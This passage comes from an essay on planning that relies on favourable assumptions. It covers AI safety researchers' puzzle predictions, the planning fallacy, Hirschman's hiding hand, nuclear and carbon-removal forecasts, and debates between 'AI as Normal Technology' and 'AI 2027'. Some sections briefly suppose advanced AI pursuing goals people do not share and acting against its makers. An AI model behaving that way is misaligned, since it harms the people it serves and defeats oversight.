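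If 70 percent had been the right figure and the results were independent, nine failures in a row would happen about 2 times in 100,000. The results may not have been independent, since all three researchers were struggling with the same unusual game. But even one researcher's three failures would happen less than 3 percent of the time.

Nine predictions are too few to measure how overconfident the researchers were. Even with a true success rate of 28 percent, all nine would fail about one time in 20. Arnold also had no control group of people who made predictions about equally hard levels without needing a doubtful assumption, so the researchers may have been overconfident about the game in general, not only about the assumptions their plans needed.

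Arnold's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group and got similar results. Arnold later tried it with a group that included more experienced AI safety researchers, several of them fairly pessimistic, and this group did better. One solved the level at the first attempt. Another failed but had predicted a suitably low chance of success. A third, whom Arnold calls Bob, gave each of three plans about a 50 percent chance of working, and all three failed. Someone with accurate estimates would see all three fail one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of overconfidence. Bob was more disturbed by the kind of mistakes, which were unlike any Bob had expected, even though the puzzle was simple and there was plenty of time to think.

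Some readers objected that the researchers' reasoning makes more sense in a puzzle than in real life. The designer of a game guarantees that each level has a solution, so if a level is impossible without a certain rule, the rule must exist. The researchers were too sure that they had ruled out every other solution. Suppose a player would normally give a rule a 10 percent chance of existing. Knowing that the level has a solution raises this to 70 percent only if the player is about 95 percent sure that there is no solution without the rule. If the player is only 50 percent sure, it rises only to about 18 percent. Nobody has guaranteed that AI alignment has a solution within reach, so the fact that a plan needs an assumption is no evidence that the assumption is true.

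Another reader thought the exercise could just as easily teach people to distrust predictions of doom, because those also depend on abstract reasoning about something unfamiliar. Others replied that the errors all favoured the researchers' own plans, and that one mistake can make a plan with many parts fail. That is a good reason to be especially doubtful about plans, but a long argument for doom can also go wrong at any step, and the second premise often rests on such an argument.

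Dmitry Vaintrob, in *Alignment is not all you need*, concluded that people should try to avoid having to solve a complex problem on the first attempt. He also objected to complete plans for making advanced AI safe, because such plans tie people to their current understanding, which is changing quickly. Arnold replied that plans will change, but that researchers should still be able to explain how their work would help with the hardest parts of the problem. He suggested planning the next step in detail, sketching the later ones and expecting surprises. Vaintrob largely agreed.

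Whether people can follow Vaintrob's advice depends on how much they can learn from weaker AI systems. If tests on those systems show how more powerful ones will behave, researchers will have many chances to correct a plan. Otherwise, they may get only one attempt with a dangerous system.

### Looking for ways to win at long odds

Yudkowsky suggested that people keep trying to improve the odds of survival, even if survival remained unlikely. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. He proposed measuring progress on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the odds counts equally. Ten doublings would raise a 1 in 1,000 chance of survival to about 51 percent. Yudkowsky doubted that people would get nearly that far, but thought they could take pride in each step. He called making such progress "dying with more dignity".

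In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish agreed with the strategy but found the name depressing. In card games such as *Magic: The Gathering*, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless they draw one of two cards from a deck of 40. The chance is 5 percent, but the player should make whatever moves would let one of those cards win. A good player can do this while knowing they will probably lose.

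This sounds much like the argument Yudkowsky attacked, and Ladish admits the risk. He tells people not to bet on one clever, unlikely scheme, and to spend most of their time looking for real outs if they don't know of any. He also distinguishes an assumption that is merely comfortable from a condition that any successful plan requires. Suppose survival requires a technical method, an agreement between companies and enough time to use both, with independent chances of 50, 20 and 10 percent. The overall chance is 1 percent. A researcher who raises the chance of finding the method from 50 to 75 percent raises the overall chance to 1.5 percent. That researcher can reasonably plan as if there will be an agreement and enough time, because the method would achieve nothing without them.

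The reasoning depends on all three being necessary. Several readers objected that a card player can count the outs, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Someone who plays to the only outs they can think of may ruin other outs without noticing. One reader expected that a hundred people following Ladish's advice separately would often work against each other. Ladish replied that he did not know of any outs, and was working on things that a solution would probably need. He thought that too few people were trying to make good plans, and that constant pessimism made the shortage worse. A leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's criticism was discouraging. That is only one person's experience, and Ladish was unsure how many people his slogan would help.

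People who think alignment is probably hard face a similar choice. In the "hard" case, powerful AI systems will by default pursue goals that people don't share and destroy what people value. In the "easy" case, some part of that picture is wrong. Working on the hard case can be the better choice even if progress there is more difficult. Suppose the hard case has a 70 percent chance of being true, and a researcher could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point in the hard case or by two points in the easy case, depending on which one they work on. Work on the hard case then adds 0.7 points on average, and work on the easy case adds 0.6. A researcher who works only on the easy case because the hard one seems hopeless assumes that the one point is really zero, and needs a reason for that assumption.

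Some alignment researchers think the easy case is more likely, and point to newer training methods that seem to work well. They may be wrong, but they are offering evidence that the assumption is true, which is a better argument than saying that we need it to be true.

### Optimism that accepts the risk

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Michael Nielsen (2024), a scientist who once worked on AI, also tries to separate hope from denial. He fears that more powerful AI will speed up the discovery of simple, cheap ways to cause a catastrophe, but he still thinks that optimists shape the future because they have the drive to act. He compares a foolish optimist to someone who learns that they have cancer, "chooses optimism" and carries on as if nothing were wrong, whereas a wise optimist accepts the diagnosis and looks for a treatment.

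Nielsen avoids forecasts in much of the essay because he thinks they encourage people to see themselves as spectators. In his view, people decide how quickly to develop AI, so they should first imagine a future they want and then use predictions to help them reach it. This is a useful correction for anyone who treats the arrival of AI as fixed. But people who have chosen a future must still compare the ways of reaching it honestly, just as the climber in the Alps had to compare jumping with waiting for rescue.

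### The planning fallacy

Imagining success in detail can also distort a forecast. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect your own project to go as planned even when you know that most similar projects have run late.

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 Canadian students when they would submit their final-year theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55.5, not counting four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Only about 30 percent finished by the date they had predicted. The researchers also asked when the students would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Fewer than half had finished even by that date.

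The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer usually did. A supervisor who multiplied each prediction by 1.6 would have been about right on average. Planners may therefore be able to correct a biased forecast if they know how far off similar forecasts have been.

In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues found that people mostly thought about how they would do the task in front of them. When they remembered earlier delays, they tended to blame unusual events that need not happen again. The bias disappeared when the researchers told people to connect their past experience with the new prediction. *Backward planning* offers a simple explanation: people plan for success, so their plans leave out what could go wrong. Asking people to imagine trouble may not be enough. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark,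 Ross and colleagues (2000) had people describe how a task might go badly, but the participants paid little attention to these descriptions when predicting when they would finish.

These results give some support to Yudkowsky's worry, since someone who plans as if a scheme will work spends a lot of time imagining it working. They do not show that wanting something makes it seem more likely. FORRT's *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, reports that a later team failed to reproduce a 2010 finding about wishful thinking. Arnold's researchers may have been 70 percent confident in their assumptions because they could imagine only one way to solve the level, rather than because they wanted to be right.

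The planning fallacy doesn't affect every task. *Self-regulation of time* notes that researchers disagree about whether people generally underestimate or overestimate how long tasks will take. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that short, simple tasks would take 99 seconds on average, and the tasks took about 94. The same people overestimated how much time they would save by using AI. Perhaps they predicted their own times well because they had done many similar tasks.

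The evidence on how to correct the bias is also mixed:

- Knowing about the bias may not help. In two studies with 322 people, Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, found that people who knew they usually finished late were no less optimistic about their current project.
- Comparing a project with similar past ones seems to work better. In four more studies with 1,425 people, Friesdorf found that this made predictions less biased in three of them.
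- Listing reasons for failure may not work. A 2004 study reported that students who did this before an exam avoided the bias, but Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, could not reproduce the result.
- Asking outsiders doesn't always help. In the 1994 experiments, observers expected other people to take longer than they really did. By contrast, *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that people betting in online prediction markets overestimated how often others would achieve their own goals.

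Comparison with past projects has the best support here, but it is hardest to use when a project has no close precedent. A student can look back at earlier essays, while someone planning how to control an AI more intelligent than any person has far fewer similar projects to compare with.

### Would a perfect reasoner have the same problems?

A perfect reasoner would never raise a probability because a plan depended on it, lose count of the assumptions, or start to believe something accepted only for the sake of a plan. These are faults in how people use the "doomed otherwise" argument, and they don't make it invalid. If the lifeboat really is the only chance, the crew should launch it, however unlikely the patch is to hold.

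But a perfect reasoner would still care about the other ship. Unexpected luck, better uses for the same resources and the harm a scheme could do are objections in principle. Each makes some options better than others even when the assumption is false, so the second premise fails and the planner has to weigh both cases.

Ordinary planners can make the practical faults less likely by writing down how probable an assumption seems before they find out that their plan needs it. Arnold's researchers said they wouldn't normally have thought their assumptions likely. If they had written down 15 percent each time and kept to it, nine failures in a row would have had about a 23 percent chance, which is unsurprising. They would also have had a reason to keep looking for another solution before making the first move.

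## What happened when large projects relied on favourable assumptions?

A dam or a power station can cost billions, and abandoning one half built is expensive. The economist Albert Hirschman nevertheless thought that optimism about such projects could do good. *The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) describes a paper mill on the Karnaphuli river in what was then East Pakistan. Local bamboo supplied about 85 percent of its raw material. A few years after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died, which happens only once every 50 to 70 years. The managers imported pulp, set up a network to collect bamboo from distant villages, and began testing other fast-growing plants. Hirschman thought the planners would probably never have built the mill if they had foreseen this trouble.

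His explanation was that people underestimate their own ingenuity because they can't foresee ideas they haven't had yet, so they will turn down good projects unless they also underestimate the difficulties. Suppose a factory should earn 100 and cost 80. Trouble will cost another 40, and ingenuity will recover 30 of that, so the true profit is 10. Planners who foresee neither the trouble nor the ingenuity expect a profit of 20 and build the factory, while those who foresee only the trouble expect a loss of 20 and don't.

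But if ingenuity recovers only 5, the factory loses 15, and planners who foresaw neither the difficulties nor the ingenuity will build it anyway. Planners who foresee both make the right choice in each case. So the hiding hand helps only people who would otherwise be too timid. Hirschman said much the same. He called it a crutch, hoped countries would soon learn to do without it, and warned that people who understate costs and exaggerate benefits have often caused disasters.

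### Do benefits make up for the extra costs?

In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested whether Hirschman's pattern is common. Hirschman had studied 11 projects, while they used records of 2,062 from 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. They divided each project's actual cost by the estimate at the time of the decision to build, and did the same for benefits, which they measured by first-year use, such as passengers on a railway or electricity from a dam. If ingenuity usually makes up for the trouble, benefits should usually exceed their estimate by more than costs do.

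| | Actual cost ÷ estimate | Actual benefit ÷ estimate | Projects that fit Hirschman's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 | 18% |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 | 17% |
| Power plants | 1.36 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 | 38% |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 | 25% |
| All eight types | 1.39 | 0.90 | 22% |

The last column covers only the 327 projects, out of 2,062, for which the researchers had both cost and benefit figures. They had cost figures for 1,603 projects and benefit figures for 786. Of the 327, 22 percent fitted Hirschman's pattern. Denmark's Great Belt bridge, for example, cost 45 percent more than planned but had 90 percent more traffic.

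The test also compares a project's results with its planners' estimates, which doesn't show whether the project was worth building. Suppose planners expect a dam to cost 100 and bring benefits of 200, but it costs 140 and brings 190. The dam counts against Hirschman, although the country is 50 better off. Even a project that exactly met both estimates would count against him.

Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, objected that the test ignored benefits over a project's whole life, its unintended effects, and the problem-solving that interested Hirschman. Ika studied 161 World Bank projects and found that Hirschman's pattern was more common. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, replied that these results came from supervisors' memories of their own projects. The supervisors rated performance from 1 to 7, and Ika counted 4 to 7 as success, so 57 percent of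 random answers would have counted as successes. Flyvbjerg also noted that the Karnaphuli mill later failed. As for later benefits, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein had found that projects with disappointing first years usually continued to disappoint.

Lepenies (2018) objected that a large statistical comparison is the wrong way to judge a qualitative idea. That defence would be stronger if Hirschman had only described particular projects. But he suggested that the hiding hand might be a "general principle of action", so it is fair to ask how often it works.

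In *A Test of Hirschman’s Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins estimated the value of 43 dams over 40 years of operation by calculating what it would have cost to generate the same electricity from fossil fuels. Twenty-three of the dams went more than 10 percent over budget. Fourteen of those were still worth more than they cost, by about $11.3 billion in total, while the other nine lost $2.3 billion. Guavio, a dam in Colombia, accounted for about three quarters of the losses.

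This is good evidence that a project can go badly over budget and still be worthwhile. It is weaker evidence that ingenuity saved the 14 dams, since higher fuel prices would make a dam look better on this measure whatever its managers did. Planners with accurate forecasts would have built those 14 and avoided the nine that lost money. Ignorance would have been useful only if the planners would otherwise have rejected good dams.

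### Nuclear power

In 1954, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". The companies that built the plants were more cautious, but their cost estimates were also far too low. The Congressional Budget Office compared estimates with results for 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. The companies expected to pay an average of $938 per kilowatt of capacity but paid $2,959, both in 2006 prices and without financing costs.

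Those figures probably understate the problem, because they include only reactors finished by 1986. CBO's *Federal Loan Guarantees for the Construction of Nuclear Power Plants* cites a study of 117 privately owned plants begun in the 1960s and 1970s, 48 of which were cancelled.

The most important favourable assumption was that each nuclear plant would be cheaper than the last. Many products get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, and forecasters commonly assumed that nuclear costs would fall by 1 to 10 percent each time total capacity doubled. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that American costs instead more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. It also examined the four most widely built standard designs separately, in case averages hid savings on particular designs. Costs rose for all four, and for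 three the first plant was the cheapest.

They then examined a standard plant whose reactor design stayed the same between 1976 and 1987. About 72 percent of the increase in its cost came from indirect expenses, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. Safety rules and poor organisation both contributed. In interviews, workers said that 75 percent of their scheduled hours were unproductive, mostly because of management problems such as missing tools, overcrowded work areas and clashing schedules. For the containment building, which stops radioactive material escaping, the researchers attributed about 30 percent of the cost increase up to 2017 to interruptions by safety staff and procedures.

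The forecasters' model was therefore wrong about the building site, though it may have been reasonable for the reactor's parts. Repetition has worked better elsewhere. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research showing that costs fell in France when the same firm built several plants of the same model, and stayed stable in Japan from 1980 to 2011.

Knowing this history did not prevent new mistakes. In 2008, CBO assumed that new American nuclear plants would cost about 25 percent less than the historical average, because of simpler designs, better regulation and a good recent record in Japan. The highest cost it considered plausible was about $4,800 per kilowatt. By 2020, the estimate for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had reached $11,000 per kilowatt. Inflation explains some of the difference, but not most of it. The owners of a similar project in South Carolina abandoned it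 in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

Infobae's *EDF ganó un 26,6% menos en 2025 tras amortización* (2026) reports that Britain's Hinkley Point C plant will cost £35 billion in 2015 prices, almost twice the original figure, and should start operating in 2030. The government now argues that the next plant, Sizewell C, will go better because its design is 85 percent the same. Hirschman noticed that promoters often win support by presenting a difficult project as a copy of a successful one. Sizewell C copies a project that is late and over budget, although the builders may still have learned from it. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee was unconvinced, and its *Sizewell C* (2026) points out that nobody anywhere has built a comparable plant on time and on budget.

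### Carbon removal in climate scenarios

Nuclear companies had working reactors when they made their estimates, but climate researchers have relied on a technology that barely existed. This technology, bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), removes carbon dioxide from the air by growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide that the power station would otherwise release. In 2001, Michael Obersteiner and colleagues proposed it as a precaution in case climate change turned out worse than expected. Within about a decade, it had become part of the main plan in most scenarios that met ambitious climate targets.

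Two features of the computer models help to explain this. First, many of them calculated the cheapest way to reach a target in 2100, and allowed the world to exceed it before then. Second, they discounted future costs. Suppose avoiding a tonne of emissions today costs £50, and removing a tonne in 60 years costs £200. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the £200 counts as about £11, so removing the tonne later is cheaper. At 2 percent, it counts as about £61, so avoiding the emissions now is cheaper. Johannes Emmerling and colleagues found in 2019 that reducing the rate from 5 to 2 percent more than halved the modelled overshoot of the carbon budget, the total the world can emit while still meeting the target.

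In *Betting on negative emissions* (2014), Sabine Fuss and colleagues counted 116 scenarios with a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C. In 101 of them, the world eventually removed more carbon dioxide than it emitted.

The climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called reliance on future carbon removal an unjust gamble in *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016). Suppose governments expect to remove 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from 2050 to 2100, and so allow an extra 500 billion tonnes of emissions before 2050. If they then remove only 2 billion tonnes a year, the 400 billion tonnes left in the air would add nearly 0.2°C of warming. Young people and poorer countries would suffer most of the harm. This case falls far short of the equal-outcome condition, because if removal doesn't work, a world that cut emissions early will be much better off than one that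 waited.

Modellers made several replies:

- A scenario describes what would have to happen to meet a target under certain conditions. It is not a forecast or a recommendation.
- Many models could find no way to meet the strictest targets without removal, because the world had already emitted so much.
- Some emissions, such as those from farming and aviation, are very hard to eliminate, so the world will probably need some removal even if it cuts everything else quickly.

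Modellers also changed their methods. In 2018, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues showed that changes such as eating less meat and switching faster to electricity could greatly reduce the need for carbon removal, though not eliminate it. In 2019, Joeri Rogelj and colleagues proposed designing scenarios around the highest temperature the world reaches, so that a scenario can't exceed the target for decades and return to it later.

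These are good answers to the charge that modellers were making careless predictions. They are less helpful if a government reads "we can still meet the target" and overlooks the condition. How often this happened is hard to measure, because nobody knows how much governments would have cut emissions if the scenarios had left out carbon removal.

The gap between the scenarios and actual removal is easier to measure. The 2024 edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, a regular assessment by an international group of researchers, put removal at about 2.2 billion tonnes a year. Almost all of that came from forests and other established ways of managing land. Newer methods, including BECCS, removed 1.3 million tonnes a year, about as much as the world emitted from fossil fuels every 18 minutes in 2025.

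In 2018, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assessed scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C in which bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) alone removed between zero and 1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2030, and up to 8 billion by 2050. Even if all the newer methods together had grown tenfold by 2026, they would have to roughly triple every year to reach 1 billion tonnes by 2030. The scenarios at the upper end for 2030 already look out of reach, though those with no BECCS are unaffected. The figures for 2050 are harder to rule out, because some technologies have grown much faster than experts expected. Official forecasts underestimated solar power for years, for example.

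### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

When planners approved the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France, they expected its Eurostar trains to carry 15.9 million passengers in the opening year. The trains carried about 2.9 million in 1995, the first full year, and still only about 11 million in 2019. The forecasters had expected the whole cross-Channel market to grow faster than it did. They also underestimated how far ferry companies would cut their prices in response to the tunnel, which is another example of Lucas's problem. Budget airlines later took many passengers too.

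Mistakes like these can be honest, the result of the planning fallacy. But promoters also have a reason to make their project look good. Suppose a government can afford only one of two railways. The first would cost 100 and bring benefits of 130, and its planners report these figures accurately. The second would cost 150 and bring benefits of 120, but its planners promise a cost of 80 and benefits of 160. The government chooses the second and loses 30 when it could have gained 30. Flyvbjerg argues in *Misrepresentation Drives Projects* that this is how bad projects displace good ones.

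Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in a 2013 newspaper column that the first budget for a public project is really just a down payment, because nobody would approve anything if they knew the true cost. This resembles Hirschman's hiding hand, except that the promoter can see the difficulties and hides them from the people who will pay.

It is hard to tell from the results alone which explanation is right. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein found no clear change in cost overruns among 1,271 projects that opened between 1927 and 2011. Honest forecasters might have improved over that period, but people often dismiss past delays as bad luck, so the lack of improvement doesn't prove dishonesty. The researchers also describe a grey area in which planners come to believe whatever helps their project.

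Projects can go over budget even when every estimate is honest and unbiased. Suppose ten railways would each cost 100, and careful estimates average 100 but range from 80 to 120. A government that picks the railway with the lowest estimate will go 25 percent over budget. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, go further and argue that the evidence for blaming overruns on the planning fallacy comes from flawed research methods. That seems too strong for nuclear power, where costs tripled, but an average overrun of 20 or 30 percent could have several causes.

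Honest errors and deliberate understatement need different remedies. Better data can correct an honest estimate, but a promoter who wants a low figure will ignore the data or try to work around it. For deliberate understatement, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein recommend independent checks, and rewards and penalties based on forecast accuracy. Sizewell C shows how weak such incentives can be. According to the Public Accounts Committee, if construction costs rise to £47.7 billion, the top of the official range, consumers could pay an extra £9.8 billion during construction and another £12 billion over the plant's life, while private investors would have to put in only £30 million more.

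### Starting from what happened to similar projects

Reference-class forecasting is a way to correct estimates without first deciding why they are wrong. It has three steps:

1. The planner finds a group of similar finished projects, called the reference class.
2. The planner works out how far each one's result differed from its estimate.
3. The planner adjusts the new estimate by enough to bring the risk of an overrun down to an acceptable level.

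In 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI advised the UK Department for Transport on how much to add to cost estimates. For a railway, they recommended adding 40 percent if the government would accept an even chance of going over budget, and 57 percent if it would accept only a one in five chance. A tram estimated at £100 million would therefore have a budget of £140 million or £157 million.

CBO's nuclear figures allow a simple test. Suppose each group of companies had increased its estimate by the average overrun of the group before it. The results, in 2006 dollars per kilowatt, would have been:

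| Construction began | Companies' estimate | Corrected estimate | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 741 | 1,549 | 2,180 |
| 1970–71 | 829 | 2,439 | 2,889 |
| 1972–73 | 1,220 | 4,252 | 3,882 |
| 1974–75 | 1,263 | 4,019 | 4,817 |
| 1976–77 | 1,630 | 6,217 | 4,377 |

The corrected figures are much closer to the actual costs in every row, though the last is 42 percent too high. However, no company could have made this correction at the time. The plants still unfinished in 1979 took an average of 12 years to build, so a company starting work in 1968 could not have known what the plants begun in 1966 would cost.

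In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (2016), Batselier and Vanhoucke compared the method with common alternatives on other real projects, and it gave the best forecasts of both cost and time. This fits Friesdorf's experiments, in which comparing a project with similar past ones usually reduced people's bias. But a better forecast doesn't guarantee a cheaper project, because contractors who know that a town has set aside an extra £57 million for its tram may find ways to spend it.

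The planner also has to decide which past projects are similar to the new one, and a promoter can choose those that make the new project look good. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gave weight to two Japanese reactors that came in close to their estimates. It mentioned a Finnish reactor that was already 18 months late, but still assumed that costs would be lower than in the past.

The choice is hardest when a technology has no close precedent. Suppose machines that filter the air can remove a tonne of carbon dioxide for $500, and the industry must double ten times. If the machines are like solar panels, which factories make in huge numbers, the cost might fall by 20 percent with each doubling and end at about $54. If they are more like nuclear plants, which workers assemble on site under difficult conditions, the cost might rise by 10 percent each time and end at about $1,300. Both comparisons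 are reasonable, because the machines have some factory-made parts but also need large sites, pipelines and storage wells.

A planner whose project has no precedent can divide it into parts that have precedents, such as the pipelines, and forecast those separately. Building a few machines first would also help, as long as the plan can change if they prove expensive. The lack of a precedent is not a good reason to use the promoter's figure. If planners have often been wrong about railways, which people have built for two centuries, they have little reason to expect their forecasts to be better for something new.

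## Which assumptions guide planning for advanced AI, and how well do they hold up?

People who plan for advanced AI disagree about whether any earlier technology is similar enough to learn from. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Two weeks earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves extremely fast. In July 2026, the group released *AI 2040*, which describes Plan A, the group's view of what governments should do instead.

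| | What a planner would assume | What the authors offer | Main danger if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI as Normal Technology* | AI will change society over decades, and people can control it by familiar methods | A description, a forecast and a guide | People are unprepared for AI they can't control |
| *AI 2027* | AI will soon automate AI research and then improve very fast | A plausible scenario, faster than the authors' median forecasts | Governments restrict a useful technology and concentrate power for nothing |
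| Plan A | The United States and China will agree to slow down | A recommendation | People prepare for an agreement that never comes |

### Treating AI like electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. The prescription works as a planning assumption, because governments that follow it would act as if AI is a tool that people can keep under control.

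The forecast relies on the delay between an invention and its effects. Researchers improve AI methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations then change how they work. That last step was slow with electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station because factory owners had not yet redesigned their buildings around production lines. A study of generative AI found a similar gap. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used it, but only for somewhere between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of all work hours.

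Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers can't avoid this argument by estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe and weighing costs against benefits. A sound estimate requires either a record of similar events, which car insurers have, or an exact model, which poker players have. Nobody has either for AI catastrophes, so the published figures are personal judgements, and they often differ by a factor of ten or more. The effects of each policy are also uncertain, and a restriction meant to reduce the danger could increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore prefer policies that will help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

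This is close to robust decision making and has a similar gap, because somebody still has to decide which futures to take seriously. In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced AI does enormous harm against the wishes of its makers and users. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that more research could tell us whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question.

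Waiting for better measurements makes sense only if they arrive in time. If a spacecraft to deflect the asteroid took six years to build, engineers would have had to start by 2026, whether or not astronomers had an answer. A 2026 critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, adds that an asteroid follows a single path, whereas the danger from AI depends on billions of future choices about how to use it, so no measurement today could settle how dangerous AI will be.

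Narayanan and Kapoor's main recommendation is resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm, wherever it comes from. They divide the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, for example by funding research on AI risks and hiring technical experts in government;
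- defending against known dangers, with early-warning systems, accident reporting and protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading AI and control over it more widely, through competition, several regulators instead of one, and open models that anyone can download.

They expect the first three groups to help whatever happens. They admit that the fourth might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend pursuing it cautiously while preparing to change course.

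But a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Suppose releasing a powerful model openly does 5 units of good if AI is a normal technology and 95 units of harm if it isn't. The release is worthwhile only if the chance that AI isn't a normal technology is below 5 percent. Anyone who supports the release has in effect judged that the chance is below that threshold, even if they think such probabilities have no sound basis.

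### Does the advice depend on the forecast?

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's group replied that AI will probably begin to improve itself within 2 to 10 years, and that this will invalidate any calculation about what AI can't do. The group also disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption, which came from cautious institutions, such as hospitals choosing official software to detect sepsis. But one study found that 76 percent of doctors were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. The group thinks the boldest users will set the pace. The boldest are the AI companies, which can use their own latest models immediately, so slow adoption by hospitals wouldn't delay an explosion in AI research.

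Narayanan and Kapoor have two replies. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they call the thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction", because people and institutions can still choose between very different futures. They also deny that their case for safety depends on slow adoption. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. They argue that the risk of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared. Software has been better than people at finding certain security flaws for years, and it made computers safer because defenders had it too, although for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

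The second reply is stronger than the first. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be)" outside the systems themselves. A limit that should exist offers no protection until someone creates it. Planning as if it already existed would repeat the mistake of the military planners who assumed that the navy would control the sea by the ninth day.

Some of the recommended policies depend on the forecast more than others. Better accident reporting is worth having on almost any view of AI, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that the policies on resilience and decentralisation could survive even though Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI cannot. Open models and the decision to leave superintelligence out of the plan are harder to defend if the forecast is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor see no need to plan for a world other than the one they describe,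 because they reject the scenarios in which AI progress suddenly accelerates.

To their credit, proponents of the view that AI is a normal technology acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves the kind of self-improvement their critics expect. They also think that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything. Waiting for proof is therefore risky, because by the time AI is clearly improving itself, a government that has prepared only for a normal technology may have little time to prepare for anything else.

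### The cost of preparing for the wrong emergency

*AI 2027* set its scenario earlier than its authors' best guesses. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, three of them gave their median dates for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when the scenario came out, and had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033 by the time of the statement. A planner might still have good reason to prepare for 2027, since a plan may matter most in a future that isn't the most likely one, but some preparations would be very expensive if the danger turned out not to be real.

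Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about nonproliferation, which means using licences, export controls or bans on open models to limit how many people have powerful AI. Governments can watch five developers more easily than five thousand, which would help if superintelligence is coming, but otherwise they will have helped a few companies dominate the market. Thousands of products might also rely on the same model and share its weaknesses, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows.

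Restrictions could also be hard to enforce. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, constant inspections and even military confrontation, although nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get and has no equivalent in AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay puts open models only months behind the best private ones, so restrictions would gain little time unless governments kept tightening them.

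The essay also describes American restrictions on encryption, which scrambles messages so outsiders can't read them. The government limited exports of encryption software and proposed giving itself a secret way to read encrypted messages, because it feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their plans. Courts and officials later removed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping.

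Opponents of restrictions like this example, but Narayanan and Kapoor mention another that points the other way. After terrorists began using dynamite, Americans accepted much more government surveillance. These examples don't show which case AI will resemble.

It seems more useful to compare the measures by how much harm each would do if the danger turned out not to be real. Narayanan and Kapoor do some of this themselves, placing safety tests before release among the milder measures and accepting that, done well, such tests could give defenders more time. A ban on open models would do far more harm. As with Cheney's one percent doctrine, a small chance of disaster can justify a precaution that does little harm without justifying one that does a lot.

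### A plan that assumes good choices

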